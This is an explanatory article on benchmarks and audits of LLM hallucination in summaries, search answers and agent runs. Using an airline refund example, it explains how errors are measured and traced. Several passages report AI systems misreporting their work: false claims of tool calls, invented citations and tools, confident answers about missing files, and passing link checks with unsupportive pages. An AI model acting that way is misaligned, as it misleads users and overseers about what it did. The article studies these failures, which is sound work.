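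Vectara built its detector, HHEM, as a classifier instead of using a chatbot as the judge, partly because it worried about an "echo chamber" of models judging similar models. HHEM is fast and is trained only to score whether a text is consistent with its source. Vectara has since also developed a prompted judge, FaithJudge, which receives examples of hallucinations that people have labelled. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* attributes this change to the limitations of existing detectors and reports that the examples substantially improve automated evaluation. Because Vectara sells its detector and has entered its own models on its leaderboard, an outside check of the detector's verdicts would be useful.

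### Why one model gets very different scores

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average score in the FACTS suite in December 2025, but on Vectara's new leaderboard it had a hallucination rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. This is partly because the FACTS average rewards knowledge and good searching, which don't help a model summarise an article. Knowledge may even hurt if the model adds facts from memory. Gemini 3 Pro also came only fourth in the FACTS test with supplied documents.

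Closed-book rates can differ even more from summarisation rates. A model could hallucinate in 4% of its summaries on Vectara's board and have a hallucination rate of 60% on AA-Omniscience. The 4% is a share of all its summaries, which were written with the article supplied. The 60% is a share of only the questions it didn't answer correctly, so if it got 30 of 100 right, it gave wrong answers to 42 of the other 70. Such a model might be a good choice for summarising contracts but a bad one for answering legal questions without them, because it recalls few facts and often guesses.

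| Practical question | Most suitable test |
|---|---|
| Will the model guess when it doesn't know and has no documents? | A closed-book test that reports wrong answers and abstentions |
| How much of a long, freely written answer is true? | Claim-by-claim checking, with a measure of coverage |
| Will it do what the user asks with a document and add nothing? | FACTS Grounding |
| Will it add anything when it summarises? | Vectara's board, read alongside summary length and answer rate |
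| Will it find a hard fact on the web? | FACTS Search |

FACTS Grounding is the closest match for the airline whose assistant answers from policy pages. The airline could use the same method with its own pages and customers' questions, and have staff label a few hundred replies to find out how often the judge is wrong.

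## Testing a model that can search

An assistant that can search for the airline's refund rule may still open an outdated page, misread the right one, add details that the page lacks, or find nothing and guess. Suppose four replies about the bereavement fare each make a claim and link to a source:

| What happened | Does the linked page exist? | Does it support the claim? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
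| The model found the old help page and repeated its 90-day rule | yes | yes | no |
| The model found the fare page but misread the 20% discount as 25% | yes | no | no |
| The model found the fare page and added that grandparents count as close family | yes | no | yes |
| The model found nothing and made up both a rule and a link | no | no | no |

The made-up link is a reference failure. The misread discount and the added grandparents are content failures, although the claim about grandparents is true. The 90-day rule is neither kind of failure, because the help page exists and contains it. A test that checks only citations would therefore pass a reply that gives the traveller the wrong rule, and one that checks only truth would pass a claim that isn't on the linked page.

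### Easy questions and hard ones

Short factual questions are now too easy to test a model with search. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking on SimpleQA, which is close to the highest score possible given the test's faulty questions.

OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* give results for longer answers without and with search. On the FActScore biographies, search lowered gpt-5-thinking's hallucination rate from 3.7% to 1.0%. On the two LongFact sets, the model made few errors even without search, and its rates fell only from 1.1% to 0.7% and from 1.4% to 0.8%.

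Real conversations are harder. In OpenAI's chart of ChatGPT traffic with browsing on, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong, compared with 9.6% for gpt-5-main, which OpenAI describes as the successor to GPT-4o. gpt-5-thinking also made more correct claims per response (7.2 against 5.9), so its lower error rate didn't come from saying less. Both models could search, so access to search doesn't explain the difference.

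Hallucination rates are much higher on *HALLUHARD*. GPT-5-thinking averaged 64.8% without search, compared with 3.7% on the biographies. Many of the HALLUHARD questions are about obscure material, and the model has to cite a source that fully supports each claim.

### How HALLUHARD works

Fan and colleagues released the test in February 2026 with 950 opening questions: 250 each about law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about coding. They took 200 of the legal questions from *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues' audit of commercial legal research tools. A typical legal question asks whether a court should admit testimony that, the night before an assault, the accused said he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The research questions draw on papers published up to 2023, so that they were probably in the models' training data. Half of these papers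 have 5 to 30 citations, and the other half have more than 1,000.

The test then runs as follows:

1. The model answers the question, under an instruction to cite a source for every factual claim.
2. A second language model plays the user, reads the conversation and asks a follow-up question. It does this twice, so each conversation has three replies.
3. A program extracts the claims that come with a citation, and the evaluator samples up to five from each reply.
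4. The judge model searches for evidence on each claim in up to five rounds. It typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF per round, and keeps the most relevant passages, about 1,500 words at most.
5. The judge checks that the source exists as cited and fully supports the claim, and counts either failure as a hallucination.

Sampling stops a long reply from counting for more than a short one, but the rate still doesn't measure coverage.

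To save money, the researchers ran only 100 questions in each of the first three fields, which gives at most 1,500 claims per field. They ran all 200 coding questions. Code often defines its own functions, so a judge that saw only one line might wrongly report that a function doesn't exist. For coding, the judge therefore reads the whole reply and fails it if it uses anything nonexistent, such as a read_jsonl function in the Python library pandas.

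Two postgraduate students checked the judge on more than 120 claims from ten replies to research questions, which took about ten hours because they had to understand the papers first. The students agreed on 93.5% of reference verdicts and 92.5% of content verdicts. The judge matched their consensus on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content, while SAFE, which uses only search snippets, matched it on 94.0% and 81.8%. In a second check, one annotator reviewed 100 of the judge's legal verdicts and agreed with 94% on references and 86% on content. Seeing the judge's decisions may have raised the agreement a little.

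The judge wrongly rejected some answers and wrongly approved others. It rejected a real physics article because the citation gave the last page as 644 instead of 645. It also approved a claim that a trademark case about the name "Fish-Fri" set a general rule on puns, although the annotator found no such rule in the court's opinion. Because content verdicts are this uncertain, a gap of a few points between two models means little, but errors like these are much less likely to explain a gap of twenty points.

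### What search fixed

Fan and colleagues tested two leading models of late 2025 with and without search. They left out Gemini's search because it returned links that the judge couldn't open.

| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
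| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding (share of replies) | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The published averages mix two units, since the coding figure is a share of replies and the others are shares of claims. Without coding, search lowers the average hallucination rate from 71.5% to 30.6% for Opus and from 60.9% to 45.7% for GPT-5.2, so Opus's advantage over GPT-5.2 with search is larger than the published averages suggest.

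Search didn't help Opus with coding or GPT-5.2 with legal cases. Both hallucination rates rose slightly, but with samples of this size the increases could be due to chance. Changing GPT-5.2's reasoning effort affected its legal answers more than search did. Its hallucination rate was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high.

The effect of search is clearest on the research questions. With search, Opus's reference failures fell from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, and its content failures fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2's reference failures fell by a similar proportion, from 28.1% to 6.4%, but its content failures fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%.

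These two kinds of failure overlap, because a source that doesn't exist can't support anything. Subtracting the reference failures from the overall rate leaves the claims that cite a real source for something it doesn't support. With search, these fell from 45.4% of all claims to 22.6% for Opus, but only from 47.2% to 46.2% for GPT-5.2, so almost all of GPT-5.2's net improvement came from citing papers that exist. This comparison slightly understates GPT-5.2's improvement, because many more of its claims had a real source once it could search. Among claims with a real source, the unsupported share fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Opus.

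Fan and colleagues suggest that file formats partly explain this. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models can't open from search results, so a model may find a paper but be unable to check its details. GPT cited research papers more often, while Claude cited many more encyclopedic sources. Some of Claude's advantage may therefore come from choosing sources that are easier for it to read. That would suit someone who wants a reliable overview, but not someone who needs the original papers.

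The judge requires the source to support every part of a claim, so a content failure rate of 50% also doesn't mean that half the claims are false. One reply cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for the advice that teachers should ask guiding questions instead of solving problems for students, and added two sample questions for a physics class. The judge failed the claim because the sample questions aren't in the book. The annotators were more lenient, but they also rejected claims that went beyond their sources.

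### Later turns and half-known facts

Hallucination rates rose over the three turns of a conversation in law, research and medicine. The model's input includes its earlier replies, and it sometimes reuses a bad citation from them. On research questions, GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references, or about 20%. Opus repeated 10 of 256, or 4%. These models could not search, so the count doesn't show whether search would prevent the repetition. The models did not repeat most of their incorrect references, so repetition probably explains only part of the rise. In coding, the rates fell because conversations that began with a broad request narrowed to fixing one function.

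In a separate experiment without long answers, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about things that were either obscure or made up. Models mostly declined to answer when a painting or paper was invented, but were more likely to guess when it was real but little known. The researchers suspect that real but obscure works leave just enough trace in the training data to prompt a guess. If so, a model that searches only when it doesn't recognise a name will not search in some of the cases where it most needs to.

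### Links to pages that may never have existed

Reference failures are the easier kind to detect, because a program can check whether a link works. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, did this for ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that had answered 100 research tasks. The ten systems' links add up to about 23,000. (The paper's total of 53,090 seems to cover all 23 systems in the collection.)

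The program requests each address. A link counts as dead if the site doesn't respond or returns any error other than "access forbidden", which usually means that the site blocks automated visitors. The program then looks up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive has a copy, the page once existed and the link is stale. If not, Rao and colleagues count the link as hallucinated. By this test, each system hallucinated between 3% and 13% of its links.

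The evidence doesn't support Rao and colleagues' claim that these figures are conservative lower bounds. The archive is incomplete, so a real page that vanished before anyone saved it counts as invented, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Elsewhere they argue the reverse, that gaps in the archive make invented links look stale, but a page that never existed won't be in the archive, with or without gaps. They also point to the "access forbidden" links they left out, but their own check found that 99.7% of a sample of those were live.

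The published rates can also undercount invented links. Some sites return a normal-looking page for any address, so an invented link to one of them counts as live. The rates could therefore be too high or too low.

The gap in the archive is easy to allow for if we assume how complete it is. Suppose it saved 80% of the real pages that later disappeared. Dividing the stale links by 0.8 gives the true number of vanished pages, and the remaining dead links are the invented ones:

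| System | Dead links | Stale | Invented, as published | Invented if the archive saved 80% | Invented if it saved 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% | 12.0% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
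| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 0% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% |

The lowest published rates are thus the least certain, and incomplete archiving could account for all of them. The high rate for Gemini's deep research agent still holds after the correction. GPT-4o's rate does too, because none of its dead links were in the archive. None of the dead links from three other OpenAI models were in the archive either, and Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that those models were writing addresses from memory instead of copying them from search results. But extra characters added to the end of a real link would produce the same pattern, and the four models had only about 109 dead links in total.

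Rao and colleagues report that deep research agents invented 10.7% of their pooled links, compared with 4.8% for models that search and answer in a single pass. The study is weak evidence about deep research agents in general because it tested only two, and their results differed. Google's Gemini agent, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links, invented them at a higher rate than Google's ordinary search models. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than both OpenAI's ordinary search models and the single-pass average.

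Errors add up quickly in long reports. Gemini's agent gave about 113 links per report, and at a rate of 13.3%, about 15 of them were apparently invented. OpenAI's agent gave about 41, of which one or two were apparently invented.

The study's second part covers 168,021 links from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered experts' questions in 32 fields. The share of dead links ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, and reached 17.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in healthcare and medicine. These figures mainly reflect how many dead pages the searches returned, because Rao and colleagues took the links from the search tools' results, not from the text of the answers. They therefore don't show that Claude invents medical sources, and readers may never have seen some of the links.

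### Letting the model check its own links

Rao and colleagues turned their method into urlhealth, an 83-line program that classifies a link as live, dead, likely invented or unknown. They gave it to three models as a tool, so each could check its links and replace the bad ones. On 435 questions, the share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

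The improvement is real, but the ratios overstate it. A link counts as unknown if the site blocks the program or the connection fails, and unknown links don't count as broken. They made up 19.7% of GPT-5.1's links in this experiment. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 unknown links from the earlier test in an ordinary browser, 11% were dead. If that also holds here, about 2% of GPT-5.1's links were dead but not counted as broken. Adding 2 percentage points to both the before and after figures would shrink its reduction from 26-fold to roughly sevenfold. The paper's breakdown also lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as likely invented, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 0.6% unless the breakdown includes links that the model later replaced.

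A model also has to act on the tool's results. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, sometimes for 14 rounds. Of its final links, 7.5% weren't live.

A live link also may not support the claim it is cited for. A model could pass the check by replacing an invented address with a real page on roughly the right subject, which would turn a reference failure into a content failure. Rao and colleagues did not measure how often this happened, but it is a serious possibility because many of GPT-5.2's claims on HALLUHARD cited real papers that didn't support them.

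### Audits of news, law and medicine

Benchmarks usually test models through a developer's interface, with instructions that ordinary users never write. Audits test the finished products instead. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages.

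The trade-press article *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* states that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy errors. Gemini, one of the four assistants tested, had significant issues in 76% of its answers, which EBU (2025) attributes largely to poor sourcing. If the assistants gave equal numbers of answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

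Despite that headline, the 45% includes answers whose facts were right but whose sources were missing or wrong, so it is not an error rate in the usual sense. The 20% is closer to a hallucination rate, but it also covers outdated information, which many researchers wouldn't call hallucination. The judges were professional journalists, so they were better qualified than most annotators. But they work for organisations whose reporting the assistants use, and the EBU and the BBC are campaigning for stricter enforcement of information-integrity laws. The broadcasters found some improvement on an earlier BBC study, and the products have changed a lot since 2025.

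Rao and colleagues trace the problem in search engines that write answers back to 2023, when Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang audited Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The engines' citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, although people rated the answers as highly useful. In work published in 2024, Wallat and colleagues found that for up to 57% of citations, the model had answered from memory and then cited a document that seemed to match. Such a citation may support the claim, but it doesn't show that the model consulted the document before answering.

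The best-known example of hallucination in law is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a court punished a New York lawyer for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer could have caught these by looking them up. A real case that doesn't establish the cited rule is harder to catch, because somebody has to read the opinion. In HALLUHARD, both models with search still failed on about a third of legal claims.

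In medicine, a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues found that models without web access gave valid links only 40% to 70% of the time, while models with search avoided inventing links. Rao and colleagues' results suggest that search-based systems in general do sometimes invent links, though the archive problem makes it hard to say how often.

Newer models do better in these fields. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card (August 2026) describes a test on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, in which a judge with web access looked for factual errors. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate was roughly 60% lower than that of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced in ChatGPT, and the reduction was about the same on two other sets of prompts. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the models under test could search, so we can't tell how much search contributed.

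### Telling a bad search from a bad reading

The airline can separate these causes by running the same test three times on its own questions. Suppose it has 200 questions about fares and refunds, each with a known answer and a page that contains that answer.

In the first run, the assistant searches as usual and gets 160 right. In the second, the airline puts the correct page directly in the prompt, and the assistant gets 190 right. So about 10 of the original 40 failures would remain even with a perfect search, and the other 30 come from the search. The airline should delete old pages and improve the search before it pays for a better model.

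For the third run, the airline removes the correct pages from the search index. The assistant can't look up the answers, so it should say that it can't find the rule or pass the question to staff. If it answers 70 of the 200 questions anyway and gets 50 of them wrong, it invents a rule in up to a quarter of the cases where search fails. The other two runs would not have revealed this, because the correct page was usually available.

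The airline should also save a copy of every page the assistant opens, because web pages change. A reply that matched the policy page on Monday may look like a content failure by Friday. With the saved copy, staff can check the reply against the version the assistant opened.

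## Tracing an error through an agent's steps

A refund agent may take a dozen steps before it replies, but the customer sees only the reply. If the agent invents a rule early on and later finds a page that happens to match it, the reply can look well sourced. To catch this error, the airline has to audit the trajectory, which is the full record of the agent's plans, tool calls, tool results and conclusions.

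### A refund that passes inspection

Suppose a traveller asks for the 20% bereavement discount 40 days after flying on a $1,600 ticket. The airline accepts such claims only before travel, but the agent never opens the terms page that gives this rule.

| Step | What the log contains | What an auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | Look up the booking, then the rule | Fits the request |
| 2. Call and result | The booking tool returns a $1,600 fare and a flight 40 days ago | Nothing wrong |
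| 3. Call and result | A search for "bereavement fare" returns the fare page, which gives the discount but no deadline | Nothing wrong |
| 4. Claim | "Travellers can claim up to 90 days after the flight" | No support in anything retrieved so far |
| 5. Plan and call | A search for "bereavement refund within 90 days" | Builds on step 4 |
| 6. Result | The old help page, which wrongly allows 90 days | Outdated page |
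| 7. Claim | The traveller qualifies for $320 | Right arithmetic, wrong rule |
| 8. Call and result | The refund tool pays $320 | Builds on step 7 |
| 9. Reply | "You qualify under our 90-day rule", with a link to the help page | The linked page supports it |

The link works, the page supports the reply and the sum is right, so only a comparison with the real rule would reveal the error. The agent had settled on 90 days before it saw the old help page that the reply links to. Staff who found the error would follow the link, wrongly blame that page and delete it, and the agent might still pay the next traveller under the same invented rule.

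An audit starts from a complete, ordered log of the agent's plans, calls, results and claims. The software that ran the calls should record them and their results, because an agent's own account of what it did may be wrong. The auditor then splits the agent's notes and reply into atomic claims and checks each against what the agent had retrieved by the time it made the claim. The 90-day claim, for example, has no support at step 4, but an auditor who checked it against the whole log would wrongly accept it because of the page from step 6.

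To find where the error began, the auditor corrects one step at a time and lets the agent continue from there. If the auditor changes step 4 to "The fare page gives no deadline", the agent may look for the deadline, find the terms page and refuse the refund. Changing step 5 to a neutral search might have the same effect, but the auditor treats step 4 as the origin because it comes first.

One rerun proves little, because agents don't do the same thing every time. If 8 of 10 reruns with the correction end in a refusal, compared with 1 of 10 reruns from the same point without it, the correction probably made the difference. The reruns also need a dummy refund tool, because with the real one, some would issue another $320 refund.

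### Auditing six research agents

Zhan and colleagues audited six deep research agents in this way for DeepHalluBench, though without the reruns. Most of the agents were commercial products with no convenient logs, so the researchers reconstructed each run from what the web page displayed. Grok's page didn't show the agent's plans, so they could check only its claims and use of evidence.

The test set contains the 75 questions, out of 322 candidates, that produced the most hallucination in two open-source agents, plus 25 questions altered so that no answer fits. It is therefore a stress test, and error rates on ordinary requests should be lower.

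The evaluation program checks claims in the final report against the documents they cite, and claims in the agent's working notes against the agent's retrieval history. For each claim, it picks the five most relevant passages. A small classifier approves the claim if it is more than 99% confident that one of the passages supports it, and a language model decides the remaining cases. If a cited claim fails, the program searches everything the agent retrieved. It labels the claim misattributed if it finds support there and fabricated if it doesn't. If a claim in the working notes is unsupported, the program also checks whether it is a reasonable inference from earlier, supported claims.

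| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Both | Parts of the request ignored | Actions built on an earlier hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 22.0% | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 22.1% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 22.0% | 18.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 22.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 27.7% | – | – |
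| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 32.0% | 28.5% | 0.9% |

Four of the agents have almost the same total, but the mix of errors differs. OpenAI's agent fabricated more and misattributed less than Perplexity's. Misattribution is the milder fault because the agent did retrieve support for the claim, although a reader who follows the citation won't find that support. A "fabricated" claim may still be true if the model learned it in training.

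The program agreed with human labels on 95.2% of claims in FEVER, a set of general claims checked against Wikipedia, and on 87.3% of claims in a scientific set. An error rate of 5% to 13% is large compared with a fabrication rate of 10% to 15%. The program is instructed to approve doubtful claims, so the true fabrication rates may be higher than those in the table.

For the parts that no existing test covers, two annotators reviewed 20 other runs, which contained about 8,800 claims and actions. At first they found discrepancies in 71% of the items. After the researchers rewrote the program's prompts and repeated the review twice, discrepancies remained in 4%. The researchers seem to have used the same 20 runs throughout, so the program would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

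Fifty of the 100 questions have a short answer or, after the researchers' changes, no answer. Salesforce's agent correctly declined 80% of the unanswerable questions, but it also declined 80% of all 50, so it must have declined about 80% of the answerable ones too. It got none of the answerable questions right. Gemini declined about seven questions, all of them answerable. Zhan and colleagues credit OpenAI's and Perplexity's agents with telling the two kinds apart. The totals support this for OpenAI's agent, which declined seven unanswerable questions and about four answerable ones. But Perplexity's agent declined about 13 answerable questions and only eight unanswerable ones.

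The audit also measured which evidence the agents used. The researchers grouped retrieved passages with similar content and counted a group as used if any passage in it supported one of the agent's claims. Among the most relevant groups, the agents ignored 83.6% of the small ones and 74.4% of the large ones. Zhan and colleagues conclude that agents prefer facts that many passages repeat. An agent with this preference could report an airline's old rule if ten travel sites still repeat it and only one page has the new rule.

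But chance alone would produce such a gap, so the comparison doesn't establish the preference, though it may be real. If an agent had a 10% chance of using each passage, whatever the passage contained, it would ignore 90% of the groups with one passage and only 73% of those with three.

### How far errors spread

Zhan and colleagues describe a "domino effect" and name propagation as one of the main reasons research agents fail. Yet their program classed only 0.2% to 1.8% of actions as propagation, less than the 4% of items on which the program and the annotators still differed.

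The figures are low partly because the score covers only planned actions, such as the search at step 5 of the refund run. If an agent states a false rule in its notes and repeats it in the report, the repetition counts as another unsupported claim, not as propagation. The rates are also per action, and the runs the annotators checked had about 155 actions each. If that is typical, the rates amount to between one affected action every three runs and nearly three per run, and even one could do harm if it is a payment.

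The researchers also traced how errors spread among claims by linking each error to later ones it might have led to. In the Gemini and OpenAI runs, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain came in the first third of the run. They take this as evidence that early mistakes cascade.

However, an early error can be linked to more later errors. If errors occur evenly through a run, links are rare, and any earlier error is equally likely to be linked to any later one, five-ninths of the chains (about 56%) will start in the first third of the run by chance. The links are also uncertain, because the program links two claims if the first entails the second, but both may come from the same misread page.

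The study did not test whether correcting an early error made the later ones disappear, as the reruns in the refund example would. It therefore shows that agents sometimes act on information they made up, but not that this explains most of their failures. Its advice to correct errors early is still sensible, since a false note is easier to fix before the agent has acted on it. But the bigger problem in its data is that roughly a fifth to a third of claims are fabricated or carry the wrong citation.

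### Can a model find the step at fault?

A person needs hours to read a run with hundreds of claims, so a judge model that could find the origin of an error would help. In *AgentHallu*, Liu and colleagues tested whether judge models can do this, using 693 runs by seven kinds of agent. The runs averaged 7.6 steps, and 443 of them ended in a wrong answer. Most of the agents used GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

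The annotators read each run to find the step at fault, using worked solutions and suggestions from language models. Even with this help, they initially agreed on the step in only 77.9% of cases, and they settled the rest by discussion. The benchmark defines the step at fault as the earliest one whose correction would repair the answer. This definition fails when a run contains two independent mistakes. If the refund agent had invented the rule and also opened the wrong booking, correcting either mistake alone would not have fixed the outcome.

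Of 13 judge models, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, identifying the faulty step in 41.1% of the runs that contained an error, compared with 8.7% for random choice. GPT-5 scored 32.7% when it read the whole run at once and 42.7% when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first error. Reading step by step used more than three times as many tokens. Longer runs were harder, and GPT-5's score fell from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of eleven or more.

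Judges did little better at the simpler task of deciding whether a run had gone wrong. GPT-5 classified 70.6% of the runs correctly, while marking every run as wrong would have been correct for 63.9%.

Errors in tool use were the hardest to locate. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 19.4% on them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14.6%. The paper's introduction gives Gemini's score as 11.6%, but that is the average of the five proprietary models. GPT-5 scored 4.9%, below the 7.2% for random choice. A missing call is especially easy to overlook. If the refund agent should have checked whether the airline had already paid the traveller but didn't, no line in the log is wrong, so the auditor has to notice that the check is missing.

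These scores are lower than they would be on ordinary runs, because Liu and colleagues kept only difficult ones. They had four models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B) judge each run, and removed every run on which all four agreed. Suppose the four models picked the same step in 300 of 1,000 wrong runs, and were correct in 270. A judge that found the right step in those 270 runs and in 41% of the other 700 would have scored about 56% on the full set.

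The filter doesn't change the order of those four models, since each loses the same number of right answers, but it makes the gaps between them look proportionally larger. It also makes models outside the four, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, look better than they should, since they may have been wrong about some of the discarded runs. And it removes the cases in which all four made the same mistake, so an airline can't use these results to judge how safe it is to rely on several models that agree.

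Qiu and colleagues tested whether newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4, could tell faulty agent runs from clean ones. They planted errors in the plans, the tool calls or the agent's reading of the results in real runs. The best model was right 72.4% of the time in English and 64.6% in Chinese. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 50% in Chinese, the same as giving every run the same verdict. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse on agent runs than on factual passages in both languages.

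The newer models were better at naming the faulty step, with up to 76.2% correct in English. Some of the gain over 41.1% may be real progress, but a planted error is probably easier to find because the edited step can clash with the steps around it. Another possible reason for the higher score is that Qiu and colleagues kept the runs on which judges agreed. In Chinese, the best score for naming the step (68.1%) came from a small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, that did worse than chance at deciding whether a run was faulty. An evaluator should therefore test a model on both tasks, using a sample of its own agent's runs, before letting the model do the audit.

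### Tools that don't exist and files that never arrived

Some errors in tool use are hallucinations in the plain sense. The refund agent might call a voucher tool that the airline never gave it. It might pass an invented booking number to a real tool, tell the traveller it has sent the money when it made no tool call, or describe a death certificate that never uploaded.

The invented voucher tool is often the least harmful of these errors, because the software can reject the call. It becomes serious if the model also makes up the tool's reply and carries on. A wrong booking number may go through because it has the right format. Most of these errors, unlike false claims about the world, can be checked without research. A program can compare tool names with the list of tools, inputs with earlier results, and reports of actions with the software's record of calls.

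In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether training models to reason makes them invent tools more often. They took 296 tools, wrote requests that each needed a particular one, and then withheld that tool. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response in both tests was to say that it couldn't do the task, and a judge model counted the responses that used or made up a tool instead.

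| Model | Hallucinated with no tools | Hallucinated with an irrelevant tool | Score on a tool-use task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Same, trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Same, trained to reason and then call tools | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| The reasoning version, told to use only the tools provided | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| The reasoning version, trained further on honest answers | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |
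| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 4.1% | 36.2% | – |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 5.4% | 56.8% | – |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 5.1% | 46.6% | – |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 8.8% | 50.7% | – |

The two training methods for Qwen2.5 used the same data and rewards, and differed only in whether the model had to reason before acting. Yin and colleagues conclude that most of the increase is associated with the reasoning rather than with reinforcement learning in general. Training on school mathematics problems without tools also raised the rates. General damage from the training is an unlikely explanation, because the model's ability to follow instructions fell by only a few points.

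Much of the jump to 90.2% could have another explanation. The reasoning version also learned to use tools much better, as its score shows, and perhaps a model that has learned to succeed by calling tools calls them more readily, however it learned. That wouldn't explain the result with mathematics.

The effect is also much weaker in the Qwen3 models. With no tools available, turning on Qwen3-8B's thinking raised the number of responses with invented tools from about 12 to 16 out of 296, which could easily be chance. The rise with an irrelevant tool, from 36.2% to 56.8%, is too large to be chance. Even with thinking on, Qwen3-8B invented tools far less often than the older Qwen2.5 did before any extra training. So a reasoning model's rate of inventing tools can be far below 90%, and the choice of model matters more than whether it reasons.

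Yin and colleagues also tested two remedies. Explicitly telling the model not to use missing tools had almost no effect. Further training on pairs of honest and dishonest answers worked better, but the score on the tool-use task fell from 0.45 to 0.34. They call this trade-off unavoidable, but testing two remedies on one small model isn't enough to show that.

A similar test can show how a model responds when files are missing. OpenAI removed all the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, and recorded how often a model answered anyway. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that o3 had given confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

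The improvement didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for two later models, split by how strictly the prompt fixed the form of the answer:

| Share of deceptive responses | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image, strict format (such as "Only output an integer") | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Web browsing tool that returns only errors | 9.4% | 9.1% |
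| Coding tasks designed to be impossible | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |

OpenAI attributes part of the rise to the strict prompts, since a model allowed to output only an integer can't say the image is missing. The strict prompts can't fully explain the rise, because the rate also rose by 20 points when the format was lenient. The 9% for GPT-5 may come from a slightly different version of the test, so the change from 9% to 34% is less certain than the change from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2.

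"Deceptive" here means the reply misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, including false reports of what tools it ran or what they returned. On real traffic, deceptive replies became much rarer while answers about missing images became more common. A low average can therefore hide a frequent failure in one situation. An agent is also more likely than a chatbot to face that situation, because the software that reads its output usually requires a fixed format. If the airline's form has a box for the refund amount and no way to enter "document missing", the agent has to put a number in it.

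OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a check closer to ordinary use. OpenAI took recent conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and used automatic labels to estimate how often the new replies were deceptive. This can show before release whether a new model is much worse overall. But OpenAI acknowledges that it can't faithfully recreate every situation in which people use the model, so the check may miss failed uploads or broken tools. The airline can test for failed uploads directly by removing the attachment from 100 old requests and counting how many the agent processes anyway.

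### Claims that pass between agents

Some systems divide the work among several agents, so that one looks up the rule, another summarises it and a third makes the payment. An invented rule may then reach the paying agent as a plain statement, with nothing to distinguish it from a rule found on a page.

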